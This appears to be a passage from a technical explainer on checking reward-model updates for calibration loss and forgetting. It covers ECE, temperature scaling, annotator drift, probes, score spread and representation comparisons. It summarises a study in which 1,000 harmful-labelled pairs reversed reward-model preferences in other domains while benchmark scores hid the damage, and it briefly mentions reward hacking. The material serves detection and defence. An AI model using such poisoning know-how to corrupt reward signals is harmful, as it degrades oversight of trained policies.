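Overall accuracy falls from 74.6% to 74.0%, a net loss of six correct pairs. ECE before the update is 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.016. Afterwards it is 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.09 + 0.7 × 0.16 = 0.130, about eight times as high. In its most confident group, the model gets 147 of 700 pairs wrong, compared with the 35 expected at 95% confidence.

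A low ECE doesn't make a reward model useful. A model that gave every pair a probability of 50% would have an ECE of zero, since half of the labels favour whichever response comes first in a random order. Developers therefore also need a measure that gets worse when the model can't tell good responses from bad ones. Two common choices are the Brier score and log loss, both of which are averages over individual pairs:

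$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bigl(1-\sigma(\text{margin}_i)\bigr)^2 \qquad \text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ln \sigma(\text{margin}_i)$$

Log loss is the usual training loss, computed on pairs the model has not trained on. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats confident mistakes. A wrong judgment at 95% confidence has a Brier score of 0.90 and a log loss of 3.0. At 99.9% confidence, the values are 1.0 and 6.9. A few extreme errors can therefore dominate log loss, while the Brier score for a pair cannot exceed 1.

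In the example, the Brier score rises from 0.170 to 0.205. When all pairs in a group have the same confidence, the score splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\text{confidence}_b-\text{accuracy}_b)^2 + \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\text{accuracy}_b\,(1-\text{accuracy}_b)$$

The left-hand sum measures miscalibration, and it rises from 0.0003 to 0.0195. The right-hand sum is small when the model sorts pairs into groups it nearly always gets right and groups it often gets wrong. It rises from 0.170 to 0.186, so the update has also made the model worse at separating easy pairs from hard ones.

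Log loss rises from 0.512 to 0.670. This is only slightly below 0.693, the score of a model that gives every pair 50%. However, the updated model still ranks 74% of pairs correctly.

### The ordering trap

Preference datasets usually list the preferred response first, so if developers compare the predicted probability that the first response wins with the label, every label is 1. Shen and colleagues point out that accuracy is then 100% among predictions above 0.5, however many mistakes the model makes.

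Because every label equals 1, the gap in each group is one minus the group's average probability, and the naive ECE is one minus the average probability that the model gives to the labels. In the example, the naive ECE falls from 0.334 to 0.301. Wider margins raise the label's probability on every pair the model gets right, and these gains outweigh the losses on the pairs it gets wrong. A developer who relied on the naive ECE would conclude that the update had improved calibration, although the true error had risen eightfold.

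One fix is to shuffle the two responses in each pair at random and set the label to 1 if the preferred response comes first and 0 otherwise. Shen and colleagues instead enter every pair in both orders, which removes the random variation from shuffling. In the example, the 700 confident pairs become 700 entries at 0.95, of which 79% have label 1, and 700 at 0.05, of which 21% have label 1. The gap is 0.16 in both groups. *RewardUQ* also uses both orders. There are still only 1,000 pairs, so developers who use both orders should resample whole pairs rather than entries when they calculate an interval.

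The other fix is to ignore the order and use confidence in the predicted winner, as in the table above. A pair counts as correct if the label matches the predicted winner. Shen and colleagues note that this gives the same ECE as entering both orders, although the plot then covers only 0.5 to 1.

Reversing a pair doesn't change its Brier score or log loss, because predicting 0.8 when the label is 1 gives the same score as predicting 0.2 when the label is 0.

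The problem still comes up in recent work. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, trained small reward models for simulated control tasks. Their dataset always puts the preferred item second, with a label of 1, which they say is why their calibration plots cover only half of the probability range. Their ECE is sound if they computed it from confidence in the predicted winner, but misleading if they used the probability of the label, and their explanation is consistent with both methods. Their Brier scores are valid either way. They compared ECE and Brier scores on one task with three seeds, where their method had the lowest ECE but the second-lowest Brier score.

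### Fitting a temperature

Once developers know that calibration has worsened, they need to know why. The simplest test is to divide all margins by one number, the temperature T:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{T}\right)$$

A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 50%, and one below 1 moves them away from it. Neither changes which response scores higher. Developers choose the temperature T that minimises log loss on one part of the legacy data, then measure calibration error on another, keeping all pairs from the same prompt in the same part. Fitting and testing on the same pairs would make the measured error slightly too low.

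If the fitting pairs follow the same pattern as the table, the best temperature after the update is about 2.18, and the three levels of confidence become 0.52, 0.62 and 0.79.

| | Before | After | After, margins divided by 2.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| ECE | 0.016 | 0.130 | 0.013 |
| Brier score | 0.170 | 0.205 | 0.186 |
| Log loss | 0.512 | 0.670 | 0.558 |

Temperature scaling removes almost all of the calibration error, so nearly all of that error was due to scale. But it reverses only about 70% of the increase in log loss. The rest of the increase comes from information the model lost in the update. Before the update, accuracy ranged from 57% in the least confident group to 93% in the most confident one. Now it ranges from 55% to 79%, and the most confident group contains 700 pairs of very mixed difficulty, which no choice of temperature can separate.

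If the update had only changed the scale of the margins, doubling each one, confidence in the three original groups would have risen to 0.60, 0.90 and 0.997, and ECE to 0.093. Dividing the margins by 2 would then have restored every number in the "before" column, including log loss.

The best temperature rises when margins grow, but it also rises when margins stay the same and the labels agree with them less often, so it helps to check the margins too. In the example, the best temperature roughly doubled from the old model's value of about 1.10, while the average size of the margins grew by only about two thirds, from 1.38 to 2.30. The rest of the increase in temperature reflects the lower accuracy of confident judgments. A best temperature well below 1 indicates that the margins have become too small for the model's accuracy.

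If a substantial ECE remains after fitting the temperature, the model's confidence is wrong in particular confidence ranges. Suppose pairs at 60% confidence are right 70% of the time, while pairs at 95% are right 85% of the time. A higher temperature would improve calibration for the 95% pairs but worsen it for the 60% pairs. A more flexible curve from margins to probabilities could correct both, but it needs more labelled pairs and can't recover lost information either.

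### When slices err in opposite directions

A single temperature also fails when different kinds of judgment need different corrections. Suppose the updated model gives 80% confidence to all 500 medical pairs and all 500 cooking pairs in a legacy set. It gets 70% of the medical pairs right and 90% of the cooking pairs. Over the whole set, confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so ECE is zero and the best temperature is 1, even though the calibration error is 0.10 on the medical pairs and 0.10 on the cooking pairs.

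Any single temperature that reduces calibration error on the medical pairs increases it on the cooking pairs, and vice versa. The medical pairs need a temperature of 1.64, which would lower the model's confidence on them to 70%. Applying that temperature to all pairs would also lower confidence on the cooking pairs to 70% and double their error to 0.20. A temperature of 0.63 would correct the cooking pairs but raise confidence on the medical pairs to 90%, 20 points above the model's accuracy on them.

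Developers should therefore compute ECE separately for each slice before averaging. Fitting a temperature to each slice is also useful for diagnosis. Using separate temperatures during policy training is harder, because someone has to decide which slice each new prompt belongs to, and some prompts, such as one about cooking for a diabetic, belong to more than one.

### Bins, small samples and intervals

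Real confidences take more than three values, so developers have to decide where each group, or bin, begins and ends. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) warn in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that ECE is sensitive to this choice. Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose a bin from 0.90 to 1.00 holds 100 pairs at 0.92 confidence with 97% accuracy and 100 pairs at 0.98 with 93%. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the bin adds nothing to ECE, even though confidence is off by 5 points for both sets of pairs.

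Narrow bins have the opposite problem. ECE adds up absolute gaps, so chance deviations in either direction make it larger and never cancel out. For a perfectly calibrated model, the average gap in a bin of $n_b$ pairs with accuracy $a$ is about

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n_b}}$$

A perfectly calibrated model tested on 1,000 pairs, with confidences near 75%, would have an average ECE of about 0.035 with ten bins of equal count and 0.077 with fifty.

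For the old model in the example, with its three groups, the same formula gives 0.017. Its measured ECE of 0.016 is therefore about what a perfectly calibrated model would show, and so is the 0.013 after temperature fitting. On a slice of only 100 pairs with the same mix of confidence, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of 0.053 from sampling noise alone. A fixed ECE limit such as 0.05 would therefore reject many perfectly calibrated models on small slices.

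Developers can find this chance level for any legacy set by simulation. They draw artificial labels from the model's probabilities, so that the model is perfectly calibrated to those labels, and then compute ECE. They repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. An observed ECE well above the simulated values is evidence of real miscalibration.

For small slices, average confidence minus accuracy is useful alongside ECE. It has no upward bias because random positive and negative deviations can cancel, and its sign shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. In the example, it rises from +0.004 to +0.130. It can't replace ECE because real errors in different regions can also cancel.

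Developers should compare ECE between rounds using the same pairs, labels and bin edges. Bins with equal numbers of pairs are fine if developers set the edges once, for instance from the pooled confidences of both versions. Otherwise the edges move with every update, and part of the change in ECE may come from regrouping the pairs.

A bootstrap over whole prompts gives an interval for the change in expected calibration error (ECE). Comparing the versions on the same resampled pairs removes much of the variation they share, but the upward bias in estimated ECE doesn't fully cancel, because it is largest for a well-calibrated model and shrinks as true calibration error grows. The measured rise in ECE therefore tends to be slightly smaller than the true rise.

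A paired bootstrap requires each version's judgment on every pair, which the table of groups doesn't include. A rough calculation that treats the two versions' judgments as independent gives an interval of about 0.08 to 0.15 for the rise of 0.114, so the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Changes in the Brier score and log loss can be computed without bins, and their standard errors come from the per-pair differences, as they do for accuracy.

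### Noisy labels and new annotators

Calibration depends on the labels as much as on the model. If new annotators relabelled the legacy set and reversed an extra 10% of the labels at random, accuracy in every group would move a fifth of the way towards 50%, so the old model's top group would drop from 93% to 84.4%. The old model's ECE would rise from 0.016 to 0.057, although the model itself had not changed.

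The way developers combine votes also affects measured calibration. If each annotator has a 75% chance of preferring response A, a model that gives A 75% is calibrated for single labels. The majority of three such annotators prefers A 84% of the time, so the same model looks underconfident on majority labels. Reward models usually train on single labels. If a legacy set has several votes per pair, developers can measure calibration on the same basis by comparing the model's probability with the share of votes.

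Noise in the training labels can lower ECE. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, the ECE of a reward model trained on UltraFeedback fell from 0.183 to 0.086, because less extreme probabilities offset some of its overconfidence. A team that chose between these models by ECE alone would pick the one trained on the corrupted labels.

A change in who does the annotating is harder to detect than random mistakes, because the new annotators may be just as careful as the old ones. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, studied how people differ in their use of a rating scale. The data came from PRISM, where ratings run from 0 to 100. Some people spread their ratings widely and others bunch them together, and some give higher ratings to everything. Raj describes each rater j by a slope and an offset that convert the reward model's score r into that person's rating:

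$$\text{rating}_j = \alpha_j\, r + \beta_j + \text{noise}$$

A person with only a few ratings gives an unreliable estimate of the slope, so Raj moves it towards the average over all raters. The weight on the personal estimate is

$$\omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

where τ² is the true variance of slopes between people and $V_j$ is the sampling variance of this person's estimate. If someone's estimated slope is 14, the average is 10, τ² is 4 and $V_j$ is 12, the weight is 0.25 and the corrected slope is 11. Offsets get the same treatment.

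For 1,394 raters, this correction reduced the error in predicting held-out ratings by 8.58%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points, compared with using one slope and offset for everyone. Using each person's uncorrected estimates reduced it by 7.02%. Part of the gain has little to do with the reward model, because a similar correction to the offsets helped even when Raj shuffled the reward scores to remove their information. The part that depended on real scores was smaller. The method made predictions worse in two of three tests with Llama-type reward models that scored coherence.

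The correction left pair accuracy unchanged at 68.34% but reduced the Bradley-Terry log loss by 5.7% on average. The typical pair hardly changed, and a minority of raters accounted for most of the gain. Raj links the gain to people with unusual offsets. This is a little puzzling, because an offset cancels out when one person compares two responses. A difference in slope would explain the gain more naturally.

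An annotator's slope works like the inverse of a temperature. If a reward model gives a pair a margin of 1.2 and the annotators' slope relative to the model is 1, they will prefer the better response 77% of the time. New annotators with a slope of 0.5 will prefer it only 65% of the time. They still agree with the model's ranking of each pair more often than not, but the model now looks overconfident, and the best temperature doubles.

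Matching the new annotators to the old ones by background probably wouldn't prevent this. Raj compared the slopes and offsets with age, gender, region, education, politics and English fluency. After correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and offset remained significant, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

A better check is to run the old reward model on the new annotators' labels. If its best temperature has also moved from 1.1 to about 2, the annotators or the labelling process changed. If the old model is still well calibrated on those labels and the new one isn't, the update caused the miscalibration. This comparison needs no extra annotation.

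### Measurements on current reward models

*RewardUQ* compared four ways of adding uncertainty estimates to a reward model, including ensembles. The reward models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters and were trained on datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs. On RewardBench, ECE was typically below 0.10. Smaller models gave many probabilities near 50%, but tended to be slightly overconfident when their probabilities were farther from 50%.

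These figures are probably favourable, because the researchers chose each model's training settings partly by requiring an ECE of no more than 0.05 on validation pairs from UltraFeedback. ECE still reached about 0.10 on another dataset, which suggests how poorly calibration can transfer between test sets. The researchers computed ECE within each category of RewardBench before averaging, so errors in safety and reasoning couldn't cancel out. Ordinary models can be much worse calibrated: Shen and colleagues reported an ECE of 0.183 for a reward model trained on clean UltraFeedback labels.

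Thies and colleagues measured calibration on RewardBench 2, where a reward model has to pick the best of four responses. They tested the Bradley-Terry models on the benchmark's public leaderboard in five categories. The probability that response i is the best follows from a generalisation of the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(i \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{r_j}}$$

The formula in the paper's appendix divides the scores without exponentiating them first. This would be wrong for ordinary Bradley-Terry scores, which can be negative, but the omission may only be a matter of notation. The researchers pooled the predictions for all four responses and sorted them into ten equal-width bins.

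Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This relationship was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for maths and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence is a poor guide to correctness in maths because one small mistake can make a whole answer wrong. The paper shows ECE for the ten best-calibrated models only in a chart. Elsewhere it gives 0.1 as an example of a high ECE, which the updated model in the worked example would exceed.

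These results can't replace a test on legacy pairs. Thies and colleagues prove that calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee calibration on the top places of a longer ranking, or vice versa. A correlation across many models also doesn't mean that accuracy and calibration move together when one model changes. In the worked example, accuracy stayed within a point.

### Calibration over several rounds

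No published study appears to track the calibration of a language-model reward model on fixed legacy sets over several update rounds. Developers who have stored every version's scores could do this without new training. For now, the evidence comes from related problems.

Zhou and Biyik's reward models each learned a single task from up to 60 comparisons, one at a time, so there was no earlier task to test them on.

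*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) covers the reverse case, a fixed reward model with a changing policy. The researchers calibrated the reward model on answers from four language models, froze it, and used it to train a fifth. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. A changing policy therefore doesn't necessarily ruin calibration, at least in a short run on questions with known answers. However, overestimates and underestimates could still cancel out in the average.

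The closest study of repeated updates concerns language models that classify text or answer multiple-choice questions. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, trained five models on sequences of tasks and retested them on all earlier tasks after each step. They mainly measured coverage, the share of questions for which the answers above a probability threshold include the right one. They set each task's threshold to give about 90% coverage, then tracked coverage as training continued.

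In the most extreme case, coverage fell from 92% to 61% over five tasks while accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value. Across seven kinds of sequence, coverage fell by an average of 20.6 points and accuracy by 5.4. Some of the contrast is less striking because accuracy started too low to fall much. In one example, coverage on a task with three possible answers fell from 87% to 34% after training on an unrelated task, while accuracy changed by only two points from its starting value of 30%, which is about the level of guessing.

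Replay protected accuracy much better than it protected coverage. On a mixed sequence of tasks, an 8-billion-parameter model lost 8.3 points of accuracy and 33.1 points of coverage under plain continued training. Replaying 5% of the old data cut the accuracy loss to 1.7 points, but coverage still fell by 22.8 points. A reward model that keeps its accuracy on old tasks through replay may therefore still need a separate calibration check.

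Shihab and colleagues also tried to restore coverage after training, using held-out labelled examples. Fitting a separate temperature for each task left a coverage loss of 11.4 points. A single new threshold for all tasks left a loss of 5.6 points, because it restored average coverage but not coverage on every task. A new threshold for each task left a loss of 1.8 points with 200 examples per task and 4.8 points with 50. Preference pairs have only two possible answers, so these numbers may not carry over to reward models. Still, a few hundred reserved pairs per slice could be enough to recalibrate after each round, provided that developers fit the correction to the updated model's scores.

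## Finding losses that average scores miss

An update can change a reward model's judgments on any subject, including subjects that no one thought to include in the legacy set. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, trained two reward models on harmful advice from one domain and found that their preferences reversed in seven others, although accuracy on a public benchmark fell by no more than about five points. The published figures are detailed enough for readers to work out which checks would have caught the damage.

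### Reversed preferences outside the trained domain

The two models are the Llama-based and Qwen-based versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, each with 8 billion parameters. Puri and Prakash fine-tuned them on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice whose labels favoured the harmful answer. They then tested the models on 799 new pairs from eight domains, including law, home safety and relationships. Each pair contained one sound and one harmful answer.

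The original models ranked all 799 pairs correctly. The Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer in 86.0% of pairs from the other seven domains after the medical training, and in 97.3% after the financial training. The medical version preferred the harmful answer in every home-safety pair but in only 55% of the relationship pairs. The Qwen-based model changed about as much.

RewardBench 2 scores showed little sign of this. The Llama-based model's score fell from 83.8% to 78.5% after the medical training and to 79.0% after the financial training, but the unmodified Qwen-based model scored only 77.9%, so a developer choosing by benchmark score would still have picked the damaged Llama-based model. Accuracy on the safety questions fell by 11.0 and 6.6 points, but accuracy on precise instruction-following fell slightly more, so the results did not suggest a problem specific to safety. The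 training seems to have taught the model to favour plausible bad advice rather than harmful responses in general, and most of the benchmark's questions test other things.

The study also included a control with harmless labels, using 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the labels favoured the politer one. Training on these pairs cut the average margin in favour of sound advice from 37.06 to 2.98 and reversed 9.5% of the judgments. The table gives the Llama-based model's results over all eight domains.

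| | Original | Politeness control | Medical, harmful labels | Financial, harmful labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer scores higher | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Average margin for sound advice | 37.06 | 2.98 | −2.63 | −3.56 |
| Standard deviation of margins | 13.31 | 2.26 | 2.26 | 2.06 |
| Angle between the two answers' representations | 27.6° | 4.0° | 3.5° | 4.0° |

### Compression and rotation

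A reward model of this kind turns each prompt and response into a long list of numbers, its representation at the last token. The output layer holds another list of the same length, and the score is the dot product of the two:

$$r = w \cdot h = \lVert w \rVert\, \lVert h \rVert \cos\alpha$$

Here *h* is the representation, *w* the output layer and α the angle between them. Training left both lengths almost unchanged, at about 145 for *h* and 0.99 for *w*, so the score depended almost entirely on the angle. In the original Llama-based model, the average angle was 77.9° for sound answers and 92.8° for harmful ones. These angles give scores of about 30 and −7, and the difference is the margin of 37.

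Fine-tuning first moved the two kinds of answer closer together, which Puri and Prakash call compression. In the politeness control, the angles ended at 89.9° and 91.1°, giving scores of about 0.1 and −2.9. Sound advice still scored higher on average, but by 3 points instead of 37.

With harmful labels, the representations of sound and harmful answers also rotated past each other. After the medical training, sound answers lay at 90.0° and harmful ones at 89.0°, so harmful answers scored about 2.6 points higher. The reversed gap was only about one degree because compression had already removed most of the original 15 degrees.

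A version saved after 10 of the 63 training steps shows that margins shrank before accuracy collapsed. In the medical run, the average margin had already fallen to 8.3, but the model still ranked 92% of the pairs correctly. In the financial run, the average margin was 9.1 and accuracy was 97%. Accuracy doesn't change when a margin shrinks from 37 to 8, or when a rotation stops short of reversing a pair's order, but it drops quickly once many small margins cross zero.

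Compression reduced the average margin by a factor of 12 but the standard deviation by only a factor of 6, which left more of the distribution below zero. A change of scale alone would have flipped no judgments. A normal distribution with a mean of 2.98 and a standard deviation of 2.26 has 9.4% of its values below zero, close to the 9.5% of judgments that reversed.

Calibration checks could also miss this loss. If the control's margins are roughly normal, its average confidence on these pairs is about 89%, and its accuracy is 90.5%. The model would look well calibrated even though it had lost almost a tenth of its correct judgments about harmful advice.

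It is unclear why the scores compressed. Puri and Prakash attribute the compression to narrow fine-tuning, since it appeared in all eight of their fine-tuned models. But their training also included a penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, that keeps scores centred near zero. In its usual form, this penalty is the coefficient times the square of the two scores' sum. If both sound answers in a control pair start at about 30, the penalty is 0.01 × 60² = 36, while the preference loss on a pair with equal scores is only 0.69. The penalty could therefore have caused part of the compression, and updates without it might compress scores less. Repeating the control without the penalty would show whether it contributed.

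Preferences can also reverse without compression. When the researchers trained the underlying Llama language model on the same pairs with DPO, the angle between sound and harmful answers widened from 19° to more than 50°, yet the share of pairs in which the model favoured the harmful answer rose from 24.8% to 66.8% after the medical training and 71.2% after the financial training. The reward model's preferences reversed more completely, so studies of forgetting that use DPO, such as the one by Bhandari and colleagues, may understate what the same data would do to a separate reward model. The comparison is rough because the researchers judged the language models by the per-token likelihood they assigned to each answer.

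### How far the result carries

The harmful labels were deliberate and consistent, whereas the mistakes in an ordinary batch of new comparisons are scattered. The rates of 86% and 97% therefore show how far a small dataset can push a reward model, but they are a poor estimate of the damage from a typical update.

The politeness control is closer to ordinary practice, but its pairs differed in more than politeness. The politer answers were also less specific, more heavily hedged and 29% longer. After this training, the model's scores correlated more strongly with hedging, and the harmful answers in the test contained more hedges on average. Some of the 9.5% may therefore reflect a stronger preference for hedged wording. The share rose to 19.4% when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters instead of an adapter.

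Almost every result comes from a single training run, and both reward models come from the same developer. Language models wrote all the training and test pairs. The researchers didn't train a policy on the damaged reward models, so the study doesn't show whether a policy would learn to give harmful advice.

### Test slices outside the updated domain

The most direct check is to score the model on labelled slices from subjects that the new data did not cover. In the politeness control, 22% of medical judgments reversed, compared with only 2% of relationship judgments. Testing only one or two other domains could easily have missed most of the damage.

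Subject names are only a rough guide to which slices are at risk. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) finds that a training step on an ordinary reward model tends to raise the scores of responses whose hidden representations point in the same direction as that of the preferred training response, and to lower the scores of those aligned with the rejected one. Developers could therefore look for legacy pairs whose representations are close to the new training data, whatever their subject, and add some distant ones for comparison. This effect explains only part of the spread in the harmful-advice experiment, where the output layer hardly changed but the representations did.

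Training on ordinary preference data produces milder gains and losses on other datasets. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained large reward models on labels from smaller ones. They trained each model on one dataset and tested it on others meant to measure the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. A Llama-based model trained on UltraFeedback beat its smaller teacher by 1.7 points on that dataset, 5.8 on HelpSteer3 and only 0.6 on Anthropic's helpfulness data. In one Qwen-based run, a gain of 0.3 points on HelpSteer3 came with a gain of 4.7 on UltraFeedback and a loss of 2.6 on Anthropic's data.

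With plain training, the larger model matched or beat its teacher in 23 of the 24 tests on other datasets. But the size of a gain in the trained domain did little to predict the gain elsewhere, and some of the advantage probably came from using a larger model.

Weak labels explain only part of the poor transfer. A Llama-based model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels scored 79.3% on HelpSteer3 but 61.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness data. A model trained on Anthropic's own labels scored 72.6% on the same Anthropic data. The datasets differ in prompts, response length, annotators and labelling rules, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference matters. The gap is still a reason for developers to test each slice rather than infer its accuracy from results on the new data.

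Testing many slices produces false alarms. If an update has no effect and a team tests 20 independent slices at the 5% level, the chance of at least one apparent loss is 64%. Retesting flagged slices on fresh pairs removes most false alarms. Small slices can also miss real losses. Even if none of 100 judgments reverses, the true reversal rate could be as high as 3%. Slices also can't reveal losses on subjects they don't cover.

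### Write probes for costly errors

A probe is a labelled pair of answers written to test whether the reward model makes one serious mistake, such as preferring an answer that tells someone to ignore an urgent symptom. Probes are useful because real conversations may contain few such answers, especially if the current policy rarely produces them.

Each kind of error needs several differently worded probes. Puri and Prakash also tested the Llama-based model on 800 pairs built around eight open-ended questions, such as what someone would do as ruler of the world. The model scored the harmful answer higher in 17% of pairs after medical training and 37% after financial training. These shares were 69% and 90% on a question about a husband, but 0% and 3% on one about historical figures, so a team that used only the historical-figures probe would have seen almost nothing wrong.

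Probe results should include margins as well as whether each answer was right or wrong. Most probes are easy for a good reward model, so its accuracy on them may stay at 100% while the margins shrink. After 10 steps of financial training, 97% of the advice pairs were still in the right order, but the average margin had fallen by three quarters.

Differences in wording can cause false alarms. If the harmful answers in a set of probes are longer or more hedged than the sound ones, an update that changes how the reward model scores length or hedging will look like a change in how it scores harm. Developers can check for this by rewriting the two answers to match in style and scoring them again. A reversal that disappears after rewriting is still a fault, but fixing it requires different training data. Probes can't detect mistakes that nobody thought to test for, and they become less informative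 with repeated use if developers start choosing training data to fix those particular pairs.

### Measure the spread of scores

The remaining checks need no labels, so developers can run them on thousands of recent prompts, including many from rare slices. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* recommends tracking score distributions during policy training, along with responses that earn unusually high rewards but do poorly on independent checks. To isolate the effect of a reward model update, developers must score the same responses before and after it, because a change in the policy alone would shift the distribution.

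For each prompt, the check compares the standard deviation of a few responses' scores under the old and new versions. If four responses score 12, 8, 4 and 0 before an update and 3, 2, 1 and 0 after it, the spread has fallen to a quarter of its original size, but the ranking is unchanged. Subtracting the same number from every score does not change the spread.

On RewardBench 2, the spread of the Llama-based model's scores fell by a factor of three to six in every category after each kind of adapter training, including the harmless control. Accuracy moved by a few points, so the change would have been much easier to notice in the spread. A drop in spread can also matter for training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can make learning extremely slow if it gives a policy's responses very similar scores, no matter how accurately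 it ranks them.

Results for image reward models suggest that the spread of a model's scores can also measure how familiar it is with the images. *HPSv3++* reports this spread among images generated from the same prompt, using 500 prompts per generator. The original model's spread was 2.79 on images from Qwen-Image, which it had never trained on, and 3.53 on images from an older, familiar generator. After the first stage of training on Qwen-Image comparisons, the spread doubled to 5.63 on Qwen-Image images but rose only to 3.65 on the older generator's images. The researchers conclude that a reward model's scores are more spread out on familiar images.

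This result is hard to reconcile with compression. The politeness control had just trained on medical advice, yet its average margin on the medical test pairs was 2.00, the smallest of the eight domains. The new labels were about politeness rather than harm, which may explain the difference. Training on a subject therefore doesn't guarantee wide margins on every question about it. The reward model's move to a new underlying network may also have contributed to the wider spread on the new images.

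A direct test found only a modest link between the spread of scores and accuracy. Training the image model to narrow its scores' spread on unlabelled images lowered accuracy on the old test set from 77.3% to 75.5%. Training it to widen the scores' spread left accuracy almost unchanged, at about 77.5%.

The spread of a model's scores stops being an independent check once developers train for it. The second stage of *HPSv3++* rewarded a wider spread and gave the model the current step of policy training as an input. When the researchers changed only that input, the spread rose in 98.3% of the test groups. On images from the oldest generator, it rose from 0.72 to 1.05, although the model had no new information about the images.

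A harmless change of scale is the most common false alarm. Fitting a temperature on labelled pairs can correct it, and comparing the rankings shows whether anything else has changed. A more serious problem is that the spread can miss reversed judgments, because swapping the scores of a good and a bad answer leaves it unchanged. In the table above, the margins have a standard deviation of 2.26 both after politeness training, which reversed 9.5% of the model's judgments, and after medical training with harmful labels, which reversed 87.6%.

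### Compare the old and new versions' choices

The simplest measure of disagreement is the share of pairs in which the old and new versions choose different responses. It would have clearly separated those two models. The original model ranked all 799 advice pairs correctly, so each new version's disagreement with it equals that version's error rate, 9.5% for one and 87.6% for the other. A developer could have computed both disagreement figures without labels.

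Disagreement also limits how much accuracy can have changed. Suppose the two versions differ on 400 of 10,000 unlabelled pairs. Accuracy on the 10,000 can't have fallen by more than 4 points, even if every change was for the worse. To find the actual change, annotators need to label only the 400. If they side with the old version on 240 and the new one on 160, the net loss is 80 pairs, or 0.8 points. McNemar's statistic is 80²/400 = 16, which is strong evidence of a decline. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) describes a system for testing new versions of machine-learning models that uses the same shortcut to reduce labelling.

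Some disagreement comes from the random seed alone, as *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), 25 reward models performed similarly on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data, especially when their underlying language models came from different pretraining runs. The normal level of disagreement is therefore higher on unfamiliar slices, and probably much higher when an update changes the underlying model. The disagreement between the old version and a retrained copy of it gives the baseline for each slice. Successful corrections also raise disagreement, so labels are needed to distinguish them from losses.

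Agreement between evaluators doesn't show that they are right. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that scores alone can't reveal an error that all evaluators share. If two versions of a reward model both give an answer 8 points, its true quality might be 8, or it might be 3 with both versions overrating it by 5. Distinguishing these cases requires outside evidence, such as a human judgment or an exact answer check.

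Comparing two versions misses errors they share, but this matters less for measuring forgetting than for judging overall quality. The two versions disagree on every lost pair, and any error they share was there before the update. The larger risk is that the unlabelled sample leaves out important pairs. If the current policy almost never gives dangerous advice, two versions can agree on nearly all its responses and still rank dangerous advice differently. The comparison should therefore include the costly-error probes as well as recent traffic. It should also include an older version of the reward model, since small changes between successive versions can add up.

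### Measure changes in the representations

Measuring the angle between two responses' representations requires access to the model's internal activations but no labels. Developers compute the cosine between the two last-token representations in each pair, average the cosines over all pairs, and convert the average to an angle. The average cosine was 0.886 for the original model, or 27.6°, and 0.998 after medical training, or 3.5°.

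The result depends heavily on where developers measure the angle. Averaged over all the tokens of each response, the representations in the Llama-based model were 29° apart before training and still 22° to 24° apart after it. Most of the compression was at the last token, the only one the output layer uses, so developers who checked only the average would have seen a small change.

The harmless control produced almost the same angle as the harmful training, so a small angle can't show that preferences have reversed. Preferences can also reverse when the angle is wide, as they did in the DPO models. The angle also depends on which pairs are tested, because two nearly identical responses should have similar representations. The test therefore needs the same varied set of pairs every time.

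Another approach compares the model's internal representation of each response before and after the update. A common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between inputs in one version of a model with those in the other. It equals 1 if the pattern of similarities is unchanged. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (Xia, 2026) tested CKA on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Across 48 fine-tuned versions, ranking by CKA on a few hundred unlabelled images had a correlation of 0.96 with ranking by accuracy kept on another task. The correlation was as high after the first of six passes through the data.

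The size of the parameter change was a less reliable indicator of lost accuracy. Training only the last block of the network at a high learning rate changed the parameters more than training the whole network at a lower rate, but it kept 83.8% of the original accuracy on the other task, compared with 22.3% when the whole network was trained. In *The Geometric Canary* (2026), CKA also tracked lost accuracy in 15 language models, with a correlation of 0.91, although the damage came from added random noise rather than further training.

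These correlations may not hold for reward models, where a reversal can depend on a small rotation of the representations relative to the output layer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that CKA ignores rotations and changes of scale that affect all representations equally. If every representation rotated together while the output layer stayed fixed, CKA would remain at 1 even though the scores could change completely. The average cosine between each response's old and new representations would detect that rotation, but it would also fall if the output layer had rotated by the same amount, leaving every score unchanged.

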